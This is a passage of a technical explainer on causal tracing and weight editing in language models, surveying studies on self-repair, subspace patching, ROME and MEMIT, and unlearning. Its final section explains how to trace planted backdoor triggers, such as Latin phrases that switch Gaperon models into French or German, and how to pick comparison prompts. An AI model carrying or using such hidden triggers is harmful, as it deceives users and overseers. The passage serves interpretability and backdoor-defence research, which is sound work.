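The comparison has some weaknesses. The main traces used each category's most probable predictions, and less probable ones depended more on the final token. The 1,000 exact recalls in GPT-2 XL came from at most 191 facts, so many were rewordings of each other and provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate facts would. The heuristics category contains only invented subjects, so some of its difference from exact recall may come from how the model processes unfamiliar names.

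### A widely used set of facts

Many studies trace the same 1,209 facts, which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Saynova and colleagues checked them and found 510 that the model might have completed using a shortcut. The wording alone suggested the answer in 335 of these, the person's name in 155, and both in 20. About 365 facts, including some of the 510, had subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the facts. Only about 478 of the 1,209 facts (40%) had a popular subject and no detected shortcut.

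A model can know a fact and also have a shortcut to it, so the 510 are not all failures of recall. But the filters miss some shortcuts, and because the set has only one wording per fact, the check could not identify guesses. The researchers do not claim that a mixture produced the original peak.

Another check is whether adding noise to the subject makes the answer less likely. The noise made the answer more likely for 22 of the 1,209 facts and reduced its probability by less than 40% for another 37. One prompt ended "professionally plays the sport of ice", which makes "hockey" the likely answer whoever the athlete is. Eight prompts contained "not", so the supposedly correct completion stated the opposite of the fact.

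### When other components compensate

A trace can also make an important component look irrelevant if later components compensate for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads compensate for the loss of the name movers.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used the 1,209 facts to measure self-repair in a version of Chinchilla with seven billion parameters and 32 layers. They calculated each layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit at the final token. They then disabled the layer by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured how far the logit fell. The logit should fall by at least the direct effect, since later layers also lose the information the disabled layer provided, but for most layers and prompts it fell by less.

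When an attention layer in the middle of the model was disabled, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the disabled layer had added 2 to the answer's logit, the logit would fall by only about 0.6. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP modules, which normally reduce the logit of the leading answer, also reduced it less once the attention layer had stopped supporting that answer. At layer 23, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

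Attention heads can compensate in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that after researchers disabled the three name movers in GPT-2 small, two heads that normally make the right name less likely accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs when only one head is disabled and the input is ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so disabling the head improved the prediction.

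Some self-repair requires no backup component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a number $S$ proportional to the state's size. Disabling a head usually makes the state smaller, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything left in the state counts for more. When nothing else responds, the change in the logit is:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

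Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. On average, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure Rushing and Nanda treat as rough. They advise against setting outputs to zero, which changes the state's size most, and suggest holding the divisor fixed or using path patching.

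Causal tracing restores clean states instead of disabling components, so it is less likely to miss a component that has a backup, but suppression can still shrink the measured effect. If a restored component adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later MLP module subtracts 0.7 in response, the measured effect is only 0.3. The 70% figure does not apply directly to the early site in fact traces, because McGrath and colleagues disabled layers at the final token rather than the last subject token.

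Self-repair is usually incomplete, so the most important components still tend to stand out. But a small effect from disabling one component is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Disabling the component and its possible backups together is a stronger test. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted text, does this by making four, six or all eight heads in a layer attend equally to every token available to them.

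### Patching one direction inside a state

Some experimenters narrow a location further by searching a hidden state for a single direction that carries the information. They then patch only the state's component along that direction. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda objected in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can succeed by activating a dormant pathway, one that the model does not use for the task.

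A network with three hidden neurons illustrates the problem. For an input $x$, the neurons take the values $x$, 0 and $x$, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The output is therefore $x$, and all of it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose the network runs on 3, which gives the state (3, 0, 3), and we patch in information from a run on 5, which gives the state (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. To raise the state's component along this direction to its value in the second run, the patch adds 1 to both neurons. The patched state is (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The patch has changed the answer from 3 to 5 without changing the third neuron, which normally carries it.

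Patching either of the first two neurons alone would leave the output at 3, so the experimenter can test the direction by removing the part that cannot affect the output and repeating the patch. If the effect disappears, the direction may have worked by using an irrelevant signal to switch on a dormant pathway.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024). They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. Experimenters who apply it may therefore reject directions they have good reason to accept. They also attributed the illusions observed in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

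The reply weakens the test as proof of an illusion, but the three-neuron example still shows that a patch can succeed without using a normal pathway. How often this matters seems to depend on the search. In their aggressive search on Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen found many successful patches that relied on abnormal activity, but they found few in GPT-2 and Pythia. The original causal traces avoid this problem because they restore the whole hidden state. In the example, restoring the whole state changes the third neuron and leaves the second at zero.

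### Masked diffusion models

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* tests how far the early MLP site extends beyond autoregressive models, which generate text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with masked positions and fills them in over several steps. It can use words on both sides of each position, so the state at "Needle", the last subject token, can depend on "is in downtown". Because that state may already reflect the question, the same peak is weaker evidence of recall than it is in GPT-2 XL.

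The experimenters compared Llama 3 with LLaDA, a diffusion model of the same size and depth trained from scratch, and Qwen2.5 with Dream, a diffusion model that started from Qwen2.5's weights. They used the set of 1,209 facts, keeping those that each model answered correctly. For the diffusion models, they added eight masked positions after the prompt and measured the answer's probability at the first one in a single forward pass.

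All four models had an early site at the last subject token, where MLP modules in the early to middle layers contributed most. A late site at the answer position depended mainly on attention. Qwen2.5 and Dream also had a smaller contribution from early attention.

The early peaks were lower in the diffusion models. Peaks also tend to be higher when a model is more confident, so the experimenters compared facts with similar clean probabilities. The table shows the highest average share of the lost probability recovered at the early site, for three of the nine confidence ranges.

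| Clean probability | Llama 3 | LLaDA | Qwen2.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 50–60% | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 90–100% | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Across all nine ranges, LLaDA's peak was 18–57% as high as Llama 3's, and Dream's was 41–72% as high as Qwen2.5's, so confidence does not account for the gap. The experimenters conclude that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. This is plausible because any token in these models, even one before the end of the subject name, can gather the whole name. Differences in how the models respond to noise might also contribute, since every trace used the same kind of corruption.

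Two other methods identified the same layers in LLaDA and Dream. One multiplied MLP outputs by gradients, and the other set ten adjacent MLP outputs to zero at the last subject token. Their rankings of the layer windows correlated with those from causal tracing at 0.90 to 0.98. This agreement makes it less likely that the noise alone created the site, although all three methods used the same set of facts.

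Three more pairs of models included some based on Llama 2 and GPT-2 Medium. In five of these six models, the strongest MLP effect was at the last subject token. In the sixth, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters called DiffuGPT-m, it was at the first subject token.

### State-space and image models

The early site also appears in a language model without attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) traced facts in Mamba, a state-space model that carries information forward in a running summary of the text. It reported strong effects in the middle layers at the last subject token and in later layers at the final token. The pattern of positions therefore doesn't depend on separate attention and MLP modules.

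Image generators match the pattern less closely. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu et al., 2023) traced visual attributes in Stable Diffusion. In the part that generates the image, the information was spread over many components, which differed between attributes. The text encoder had a single important site at the last subject token, but it was in the first self-attention layer instead of a middle MLP module.

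### When the prompt contains the answer

Applications often retrieve documents and place them before the user's question, so the model can copy an answer instead of recalling it. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) traced Llama 2 7B and Phi-2 with and without a passage that contained the answer. On 50 facts in Llama 2, the average indirect effect of MLP modules at the last subject token fell from 0.2 without the passage to 0.0375 with it.

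This fivefold drop is hard to interpret because the experimenters added noise only to the subject when there was no passage, but to both the subject and the whole passage when there was one. Restoring the subject's MLP outputs may have helped less with the passage present because the passage was still corrupted, even if those modules were supplying the same information.

The knockout experiments left the input intact. With the passage present, blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the question reduced the answer's probability by less than 5%. Blocking its attention to the answer in the passage reduced it by about 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2. This is better evidence that the models relied more on the passage, but it does not show that recall had stopped, because the passage could compensate for a blocked subject.

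*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) avoided this ambiguity by making the passage contradict the model's knowledge. The researchers studied ATLAS, an encoder-decoder model trained to use retrieved documents, and kept only questions that it could answer both with and without a passage. They then replaced the answer in the passage with a wrong one. When asked for the capital of Sweden, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95 if the passage named Milan as Sweden's capital, but "Stockholm" with a probability of 0.64 if the passage named Milan as Italy's capital.

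When ATLAS copied from the passage, the effects were concentrated at the tokens of the replaced answer and close to zero elsewhere. This is partly because only the answer differed between the two passages, so the near-zero effects at the subject's tokens do not show that the subject was irrelevant.

A second experiment added noise to the passage's subject or to the words that state the relation. Both had a similar influence on whether ATLAS used the wrong answer from the passage. The important states were at these tokens in the early layers, and the effect shifted towards the answer in later layers. Farahani and Johansson interpret this as the model first assessing whether the passage is relevant and then extracting the answer. ATLAS learned to work with retrieved documents of varying quality, so ordinary language models may handle passages differently.

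### Checks for a published trace

A reader can apply the following checks to a published trace, starting with the prompts:

1. Replace the subject with a pronoun or an invented name of the same kind. If the model still gives the answer, its original prediction may not have depended on the fact.
2. Look for the total effect on each prompt as well as the average. A prompt whose answer survives the corruption says little about how the model uses the subject.
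3. Find out what share of facts peak at the claimed location. Count rewordings of one fact together, and compare raw effects with effects divided by each prompt's total effect. If the peak weakens after this division, a few confident predictions may have dominated the average.
4. If the study dismisses a component, check whether the experimenters disabled it together with possible backups. A component with a large direct effect but little effect when disabled is a likely case of self-repair.
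5. If the study patches a single direction, look for a comparison with patching the whole state, and for results on prompts that played no part in finding the direction.
6. Search the rest of the prompt for the answer or words that suggest it. When a study compares two kinds of prompt, check that the experimenters damaged the same tokens in both.
7. If the study extends a location to a new model, look for a fresh trace on facts that the new model knows, a comparison at similar confidence, and a second method that does not rely on the same corruption.

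## Testing the location by editing weights

Causal tracing changes a model's activations during a run but not its weights. Editing the weights tests a location in a different way. If an MLP module stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing that module's weights should be enough to make the model place the tower in Paris, and should alter little else. Meng and colleagues used this test to support their hypothesis about the middle MLP layers. Their edits worked, but in later experiments, edits also worked in layers where tracing shows little sign of the fact.

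### The output matrix as a memory

Under the hypothesis, the neuron activations at the last subject token are the key, $k$, and the module's output matrix, $W$, turns them into the value, $Wk$. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, we need a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps the Space Needle's key $k_*$ to a new value $v_*$ and changes the values for other keys as little as possible. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method Meng and colleagues developed for the test, calculates this matrix directly.

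Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. The derivation assumes that training has left $W$ at the least-squares solution, which minimises $\|WK - V\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

$$WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$$

The edited matrix minimises the same error under the constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. To enforce the constraint, we add a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $\Lambda$, and look for the stationary point of:

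$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^{\top}(\hat{W}k_* - v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat{W}$ to zero gives:

$$\hat{W}KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$. Because $C$ is symmetric, and assuming it has an inverse:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

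Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and applying the constraint gives the remaining unknown:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator is the gap between the new value and the old one. Every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$, so the update has rank one. The factor $C^{-1}$ concentrates the change on neurons that other keys use less.

Suppose a module has two neurons, and its output has two coordinates, one for "Seattle" and one for "Paris". The memory contains the key (1, 0) nine times, for unrelated subjects, and the key (0, 1) once, for another Seattle landmark. The Space Needle activates both neurons, so its key is (1, 1). The matrices are:

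$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The old value for the Space Needle is (1, 0), meaning "Seattle", and we want (0, 1), meaning "Paris". The gap is (−1, 1). Since $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1/9, 1) and its product with $k_*$ is 10/9, the edit gives:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & -0.9 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

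The Space Needle now produces (0, 1), as intended. The nine unrelated subjects barely change, from (0, 0) to (−0.1, 0.1). But the other landmark moves from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0.9), so the model now places it in Paris too. The total squared error is 1.8, compared with 5 if we had divided the change equally between the two neurons. A real module has thousands of neurons, so keys can overlap less. Similar subjects may still have similar keys, though, so a good test has to include such subjects.

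Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text because nobody has a record of the keys from training. To find $k_*$, they place 50 short random texts before the subject's name and average the neuron activations at the name's last token. They find $v_*$ by using gradient descent to search for a module output that makes the model predict the new answer. They also penalise changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the edit doesn't change what kind of thing the model says the Space Needle is.

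The new value can therefore be any vector that produces "Paris" from that module. The calculation doesn't require the module's old output to have contained "Seattle".

### How well the edits work

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL using 7,500 CounterFact records, each of which supplies a false answer to insert. They counted an edit as successful if the false answer became more probable than the true one, and applied the same criterion to rephrased prompts. To check for side effects, they counted how often the original answer remained more probable than the inserted one for neighbouring subjects of which it is also true, such as other places in Seattle. The table compares ROME with other methods, including MEND, which uses a separate network, trained in advance, to predict the weight changes.

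| Method | New answer wins on the edited prompt | New answer wins on paraphrases | Neighbouring subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |

Every method could make the model repeat the new answer, but only ROME did well on both paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. In GPT-J, it succeeded on 99.9% of edited prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases, and the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 83.0% to 78.9%.

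These percentages show only which of two answers is more probable. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the other answer's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompts but 62.7 on paraphrases, so the edits were weaker when the wording changed.

The choice of unrelated facts also affects whether a test detects side effects. The question-answering dataset zsRE uses randomly chosen facts, and accuracy on them was 24.2% both before and after ROME's edits. The other methods scored nearly the same, although several seriously damaged the model's predictions about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact.

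In one example, Meng and colleagues edited a model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine, so the edit had affected more than the word "medicine" after one prompt. The model's description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, did not change. However, edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change which landmark the model gives for Seattle, so that needs a separate edit.

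Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens to compare them with the traces. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at the eighteenth layer, near the centre of the peak in the windowed traces. When they edited attention modules in the late layers instead, the model repeated the new answer but did not generalise well. They concluded that the middle MLP modules store the facts. But they compared the average edit with the average trace, which does not show whether a particular fact is easiest to edit where its own trace peaks.

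### From one layer to a range

ROME changes one fact at a time, while MEMIT inserts thousands together. Meng and colleagues used the traces to select a range of layers for MEMIT. In GPT-J, they selected layers 3 to 8, the range found by the frozen-module test.

For each fact, MEMIT first finds a state at layer 8 that makes the model give the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3, changing the module at each layer to supply part of the difference between the current state and the new one. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each change affects the later layers, so the method recalculates their keys after every step.

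Within a layer, an exact constraint for each new fact could be too restrictive, so MEMIT minimises the combined error on old and new associations. If $K_1$ contains the new keys and $R$ the gaps between their desired and current values, the change to the weights is:

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

Here $C_0$ summarises the existing keys, and scaling it up preserves old associations better but stores new ones less accurately. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's accuracy was 96.7% on the edited questions and 89.7% on paraphrases. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%, whereas applying ROME 10,000 times in succession reduced it to 0.9%.

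### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested whether a fact's trace predicts how successfully it can be edited. They took the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside the range of layers that MEMIT edits.

They measured an edit by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the rewrite score is:

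$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 therefore scores 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. For the trace, they used the fractional effect of their five-layer MLP windows, taking the largest value across tokens.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative at layer 6, at −0.13, and close to zero at most other layers. If edits worked best where a fact is stored, the correlation at layer 6 should have been positive, because facts with a strong tracing effect there would have been easier to edit. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so ROME could change facts at almost any layer.

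The researchers then used regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The rewrite score is a rather insensitive measure here because edits nearly always succeed at eight of the nine layers, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably comes largely from the failure at the last layer. Paraphrases are a better test because their scores varied more. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of that variation, but adding the tracing effect still raised this by just 2.4 points. So the near-perfect rewrite scores can't be the whole reason that tracing predicts so little.

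Another possible explanation is that most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit reaches part of them. Hase and colleagues tested this on the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three other layers had at least half the peak effect. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, for traces measured only at the last subject token, and for facts located by setting activations to zero.

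### Making the edit more like the trace

Hase and colleagues designed four other tasks to test whether inserting a false fact is too different from tracing a true one. They ran each task with four methods: ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one or five layers with a limit on the weight changes. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". The last column gives the range, across the four methods, of the gain from adding the tracing effect to a regression that already includes the layer.

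| Task | Goal of the edit | Gain from tracing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.1–0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise obscures the subject | 0–1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0–0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 0–1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make the model answer "Spain" while noise obscures the subject | 0.3–3.2 |

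The Fact Erasure result is especially surprising, since we might expect removing a fact to depend more on where it is stored than replacing it does.

Fact Forcing is the task most similar to causal tracing. Both start with a noisy subject and try to recover the true answer, but Fact Forcing changes weights while causal tracing restores activations. Hase and colleagues attribute Fact Forcing's better match with the tracing results to the noise, because the other tasks rule out the choice of answer and the direction of the change as explanations. The tracing effect still added only 2.7 points when they fine-tuned one layer, 3.2 when they fine-tuned five, and 0.3 when they used ROME.

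Even in Fact Forcing, a trace restores the activation that a layer produced in the clean run, so it can have an effect only if that activation carries useful information. An edit can make the layer produce something new, so a layer that normally contributes little to recalling Spain can still be changed to add a vector that leads to "Spain", provided that later layers can use it. This difference may explain why the match stayed weak, but the experiment does not test that directly.

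### What each result can establish

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because the hidden state is a sum of contributions from every layer. Suppose the modules in layers 4 to 9 together add 6 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit makes layer 15 add 10 to the logit of "Paris". If nothing else changes, the model now answers "Paris", but the modules in layers 4 to 9 still add 6 to the logit of "Seattle".

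In this example, a successful edit at layer 15 would not show that the layer had stored the original fact. A trace of the original model that pointed to layers 4 to 9 would still be correct about where the information came from, but it would be a poor guide to where an edit could succeed, because an edit at layer 15 also works.

Hase and colleagues similarly argue that a trace shows which states carry information about the fact, while an edit shows where a change can alter the answer. They note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, the position the traces identified, and they do not reject the traces. But their results undermine using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit, and treating a successful edit as confirmation of the trace.

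Their experiments used short English prompts and two models, neither larger than six billion parameters. They also treated each fact as having one trace, but rewording the prompt can move the peak. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing and editing facts, traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on which of three wordings the prompt used. For the Space Needle, changing "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only two facts, and some wordings ask for a city more clearly than others, but they illustrate why it is hard to assign a fact to a single layer.

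The location can also depend on the form of the knowledge. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions had their strongest effects in layers 2–4, while specific instances of the same kind of knowledge had theirs in layers 13–15, so the paper edited the two groups of layers separately. Further training can also change which layer has the strongest effect. In *Moir* (2026), the average peak for facts in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

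### Choosing edit layers in newer models

Researchers still disagree about whether to use causal traces to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* uses them to select the adjacent layers with the largest total effect in each model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further evidence that tracing scores predict edit success poorly, and instead chooses layers using gradients for the old and new answers.

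*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared traces with direct measurements of edit success. In both diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, editing worked best at the last subject token and much worse after the subject. The best layers only partly overlapped with the traced site, so the paper chose the layers for each model by trying edits. This takes more work but measures edit success directly.

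Traces were more helpful in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which edited models that process both speech and text. Edits worked better at layers and word positions with higher tracing effects. In the text part of the model, edits at the subject's last word worked better than edits at its first, as in GPT-2 XL. For speech, edits at the first word worked better, and that word also had the stronger tracing effect.

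This is consistent with Hase and colleagues' results, because the audio study compared average effects for a few configurations instead of predicting the best layer for each fact. An average trace can identify a good region even if differences between individual traces within that region are uninformative.

The practical advantage can also be small. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by tracing with editing the last three layers in a multimodal version of Gemma 3. Tracing raised edit success from 94.77% to 95.22%. One measure of generalisation rose from 70.90 to 75.01, but one measure of how well other knowledge survived fell from 19.83 to 17.43.

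### Are edits evidence of location?

Even if an edit works much better at a proposed location than elsewhere, the difference may come from the editing method. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) demonstrated this for edits meant to make Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, more truthful. They followed an earlier method that uses probes to find 16 heads whose activations distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those activations towards the average for true answers.

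Shifting the 16 chosen heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than shifting 16 random ones did, which at first seemed convincing evidence for the location. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$). But the experimenters had calculated the shifts from the same activations they had used to choose the heads, which could favour the chosen heads. A head whose activations separate true and false answers poorly also gives a noisy estimate of which way to shift.

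Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. The edits to the chosen heads were now about as effective as training the attention output weights throughout the model, but edits to random sets of heads were often just as effective. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits matched the result for the whole model. None of the five heads had high probe accuracy, so even a successful edit to a single head did not identify a unique location for truthfulness.

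The chosen heads had a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have been special in some way. Truthfulness is also a broad tendency and may be easier to influence from many places than a single fact is. The experiment used probes to choose the heads, so it doesn't test causal tracing directly. It does provide a useful control, which is to optimise the edit separately at the proposed location and at random locations of the same size. Without this comparison, a successful edit may show only that the location has enough influence over the output.

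### Does locating a fact help remove it?

After an edit, a model that gives the new answer may still hold the old fact in a form that other prompts or further training can recover. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) replied to Hase and colleagues by testing whether the location of an edit makes it harder to undo, rather than whether it makes the edit succeed at first.

They compared components chosen by their effect on the output, using methods such as causal tracing, with MLP modules that appear to look up facts about the subject. For facts about athletes, they found these modules by training probes on each layer and selecting the layers where the athlete's sport rapidly became easier to decode. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer to the output, then the MLP modules that feed into those components. They fine-tuned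 only the chosen components in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, with the same number of trainable weights for each localization method.

In one task, they replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes and then asked about them in a multiple-choice format that the edit had not used. Models with edited lookup modules gave the new sport more than 40% more often than models edited at any other location. They then retrained each model on the correct sports for half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the removed facts when causal tracing had chosen the location, but only about 20% when the lookup modules had been edited.

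Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to where the edit acts. If it changes only the components that turn a fact into an answer, the fact remains available in earlier states, and a question in another format or further training can recover it. After edits at the traced locations, probes of the early layers could still identify the original sport for almost all the edited athletes, but they could do so much less often after edits to the lookup modules. The experimenters had used probes to choose the lookup modules, so this comparison is partly circular. The multiple-choice and retraining results don't have this problem.

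The advantage did not appear in every test. When replacing the sport of every basketball player, all the locations performed about equally well on most measures. Retraining was informative only in the task with 16 or 64 athletes. When the task covered every player of one sport, the model could too easily relearn some of the facts from others, and with CounterFact none of the methods allowed much recovery.

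The comparison by Guo and colleagues shows that locating components can help with removal if the method identifies what they do, but it does not show that every use of causal tracing selects the wrong components. Meng and colleagues used their traces to identify MLP modules at the last subject token, which is also where the lookup modules should act. Guo and colleagues instead ranked components across the model by their effect on the output, which tended to favour those that extract the answer.

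In all these studies, nobody knows where the model really stored the facts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created models in which the location was known in advance. They trained OLMo models with one billion and seven billion parameters on the phone numbers, birth cities and other personal details of 1,200 fictional people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a different random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could update only their group's weights, while ordinary text could update the whole model.

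The experimenters then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details of some groups and keep the others. The methods often suppressed the answers, but their changes matched the assigned weights poorly, and attacks could recover the details. When the experimenters specified which weights a simple gradient-based method should change, it removed the details effectively and resisted the same attacks.

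This is the clearest evidence that an accurate location can help with removal, because the comparison doesn't rely on another method to define the right answer. But ordinary training does not confine each fact to a random scatter of weights, and a trace that identifies a layer or module could not be expected to find such a pattern. The experiment shows the benefit of knowing exactly which weights to change, which causal tracing does not reveal.

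## Setting up a trace for a backdoor

An experimenter who knows a backdoor's trigger can trace the backdoor with the same steps used to trace a fact. The table below shows how the parts of the two traces correspond. A later section covers models whose trigger is unknown.

| Fact | Backdoor |
|---|---|
| Subject ("Space Needle") | Trigger |
| Relation ("is in downtown") | The rest of the prompt |
| Object ("Seattle") | Planted response |
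| Run on the intact prompt | Run with the real trigger |
| Run with noise on the subject | Run without the real trigger |
| Keep facts that the model completes correctly | Keep prompts on which the behaviour appears only with the trigger |

Researchers use the word "clean" in opposite ways. In *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a clean prompt has no trigger. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), the clean prompt contains the real trigger, because that prompt produces the behaviour under study. Below, a run is "triggered" if its prompt contains the real trigger and "untriggered" if it doesn't.

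### What to compare the trigger with

The simplest untriggered prompt is the same prompt without the trigger, which is what Yu and colleagues use. But adding a trigger also makes the prompt longer, shifts the words after it to later positions and introduces odd text. A head that responds to any of these changes could look like part of the backdoor. The trigger's tokens also have no counterparts in the shorter prompt, so the experimenter can only compare states at tokens both prompts share.

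A fake trigger of the same length avoids these problems. Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. For each real trigger, Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin phrases that matched it in the number of tokens in each word. They used several so that the peculiarities of one phrase would not determine the result. Swapping the real trigger for a fake one is like replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, the kind of corruption that Zhang and Nanda recommend for facts.

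A head that recognises a single word of the real trigger will still behave differently when the trigger is fake. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) therefore also scrambled the nine tokens of the French trigger. Rearranging its three words would not have been enough, because four of the five rearrangements still switched the language at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, a complete reversal, did so about 70% of the time. An experimenter should check that a proposed comparison doesn't itself activate the backdoor.

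For most of their traces, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the trigger's token vectors with random noise, whereas the original method for facts adds noise to the vectors.

| Untriggered prompt | What stays the same | What else the trace may pick up |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | The rest of the text | Changes in length and position, and the presence of odd text |
| Fake trigger | The rest of the text, its length and the kind of phrase | Responses to individual words of the trigger |
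| Scrambled trigger | The rest of the text, its length and the set of tokens | Responses to intact words |
| Noise on the trigger | The rest of the text and its length | Abnormal behaviour caused by the noise |

### Which way to patch, and whether to average

Copying a component's activations from a triggered run into an untriggered one tests whether the component can produce the backdoor behaviour without the trigger. Copying them in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, which is more relevant to removing the backdoor.

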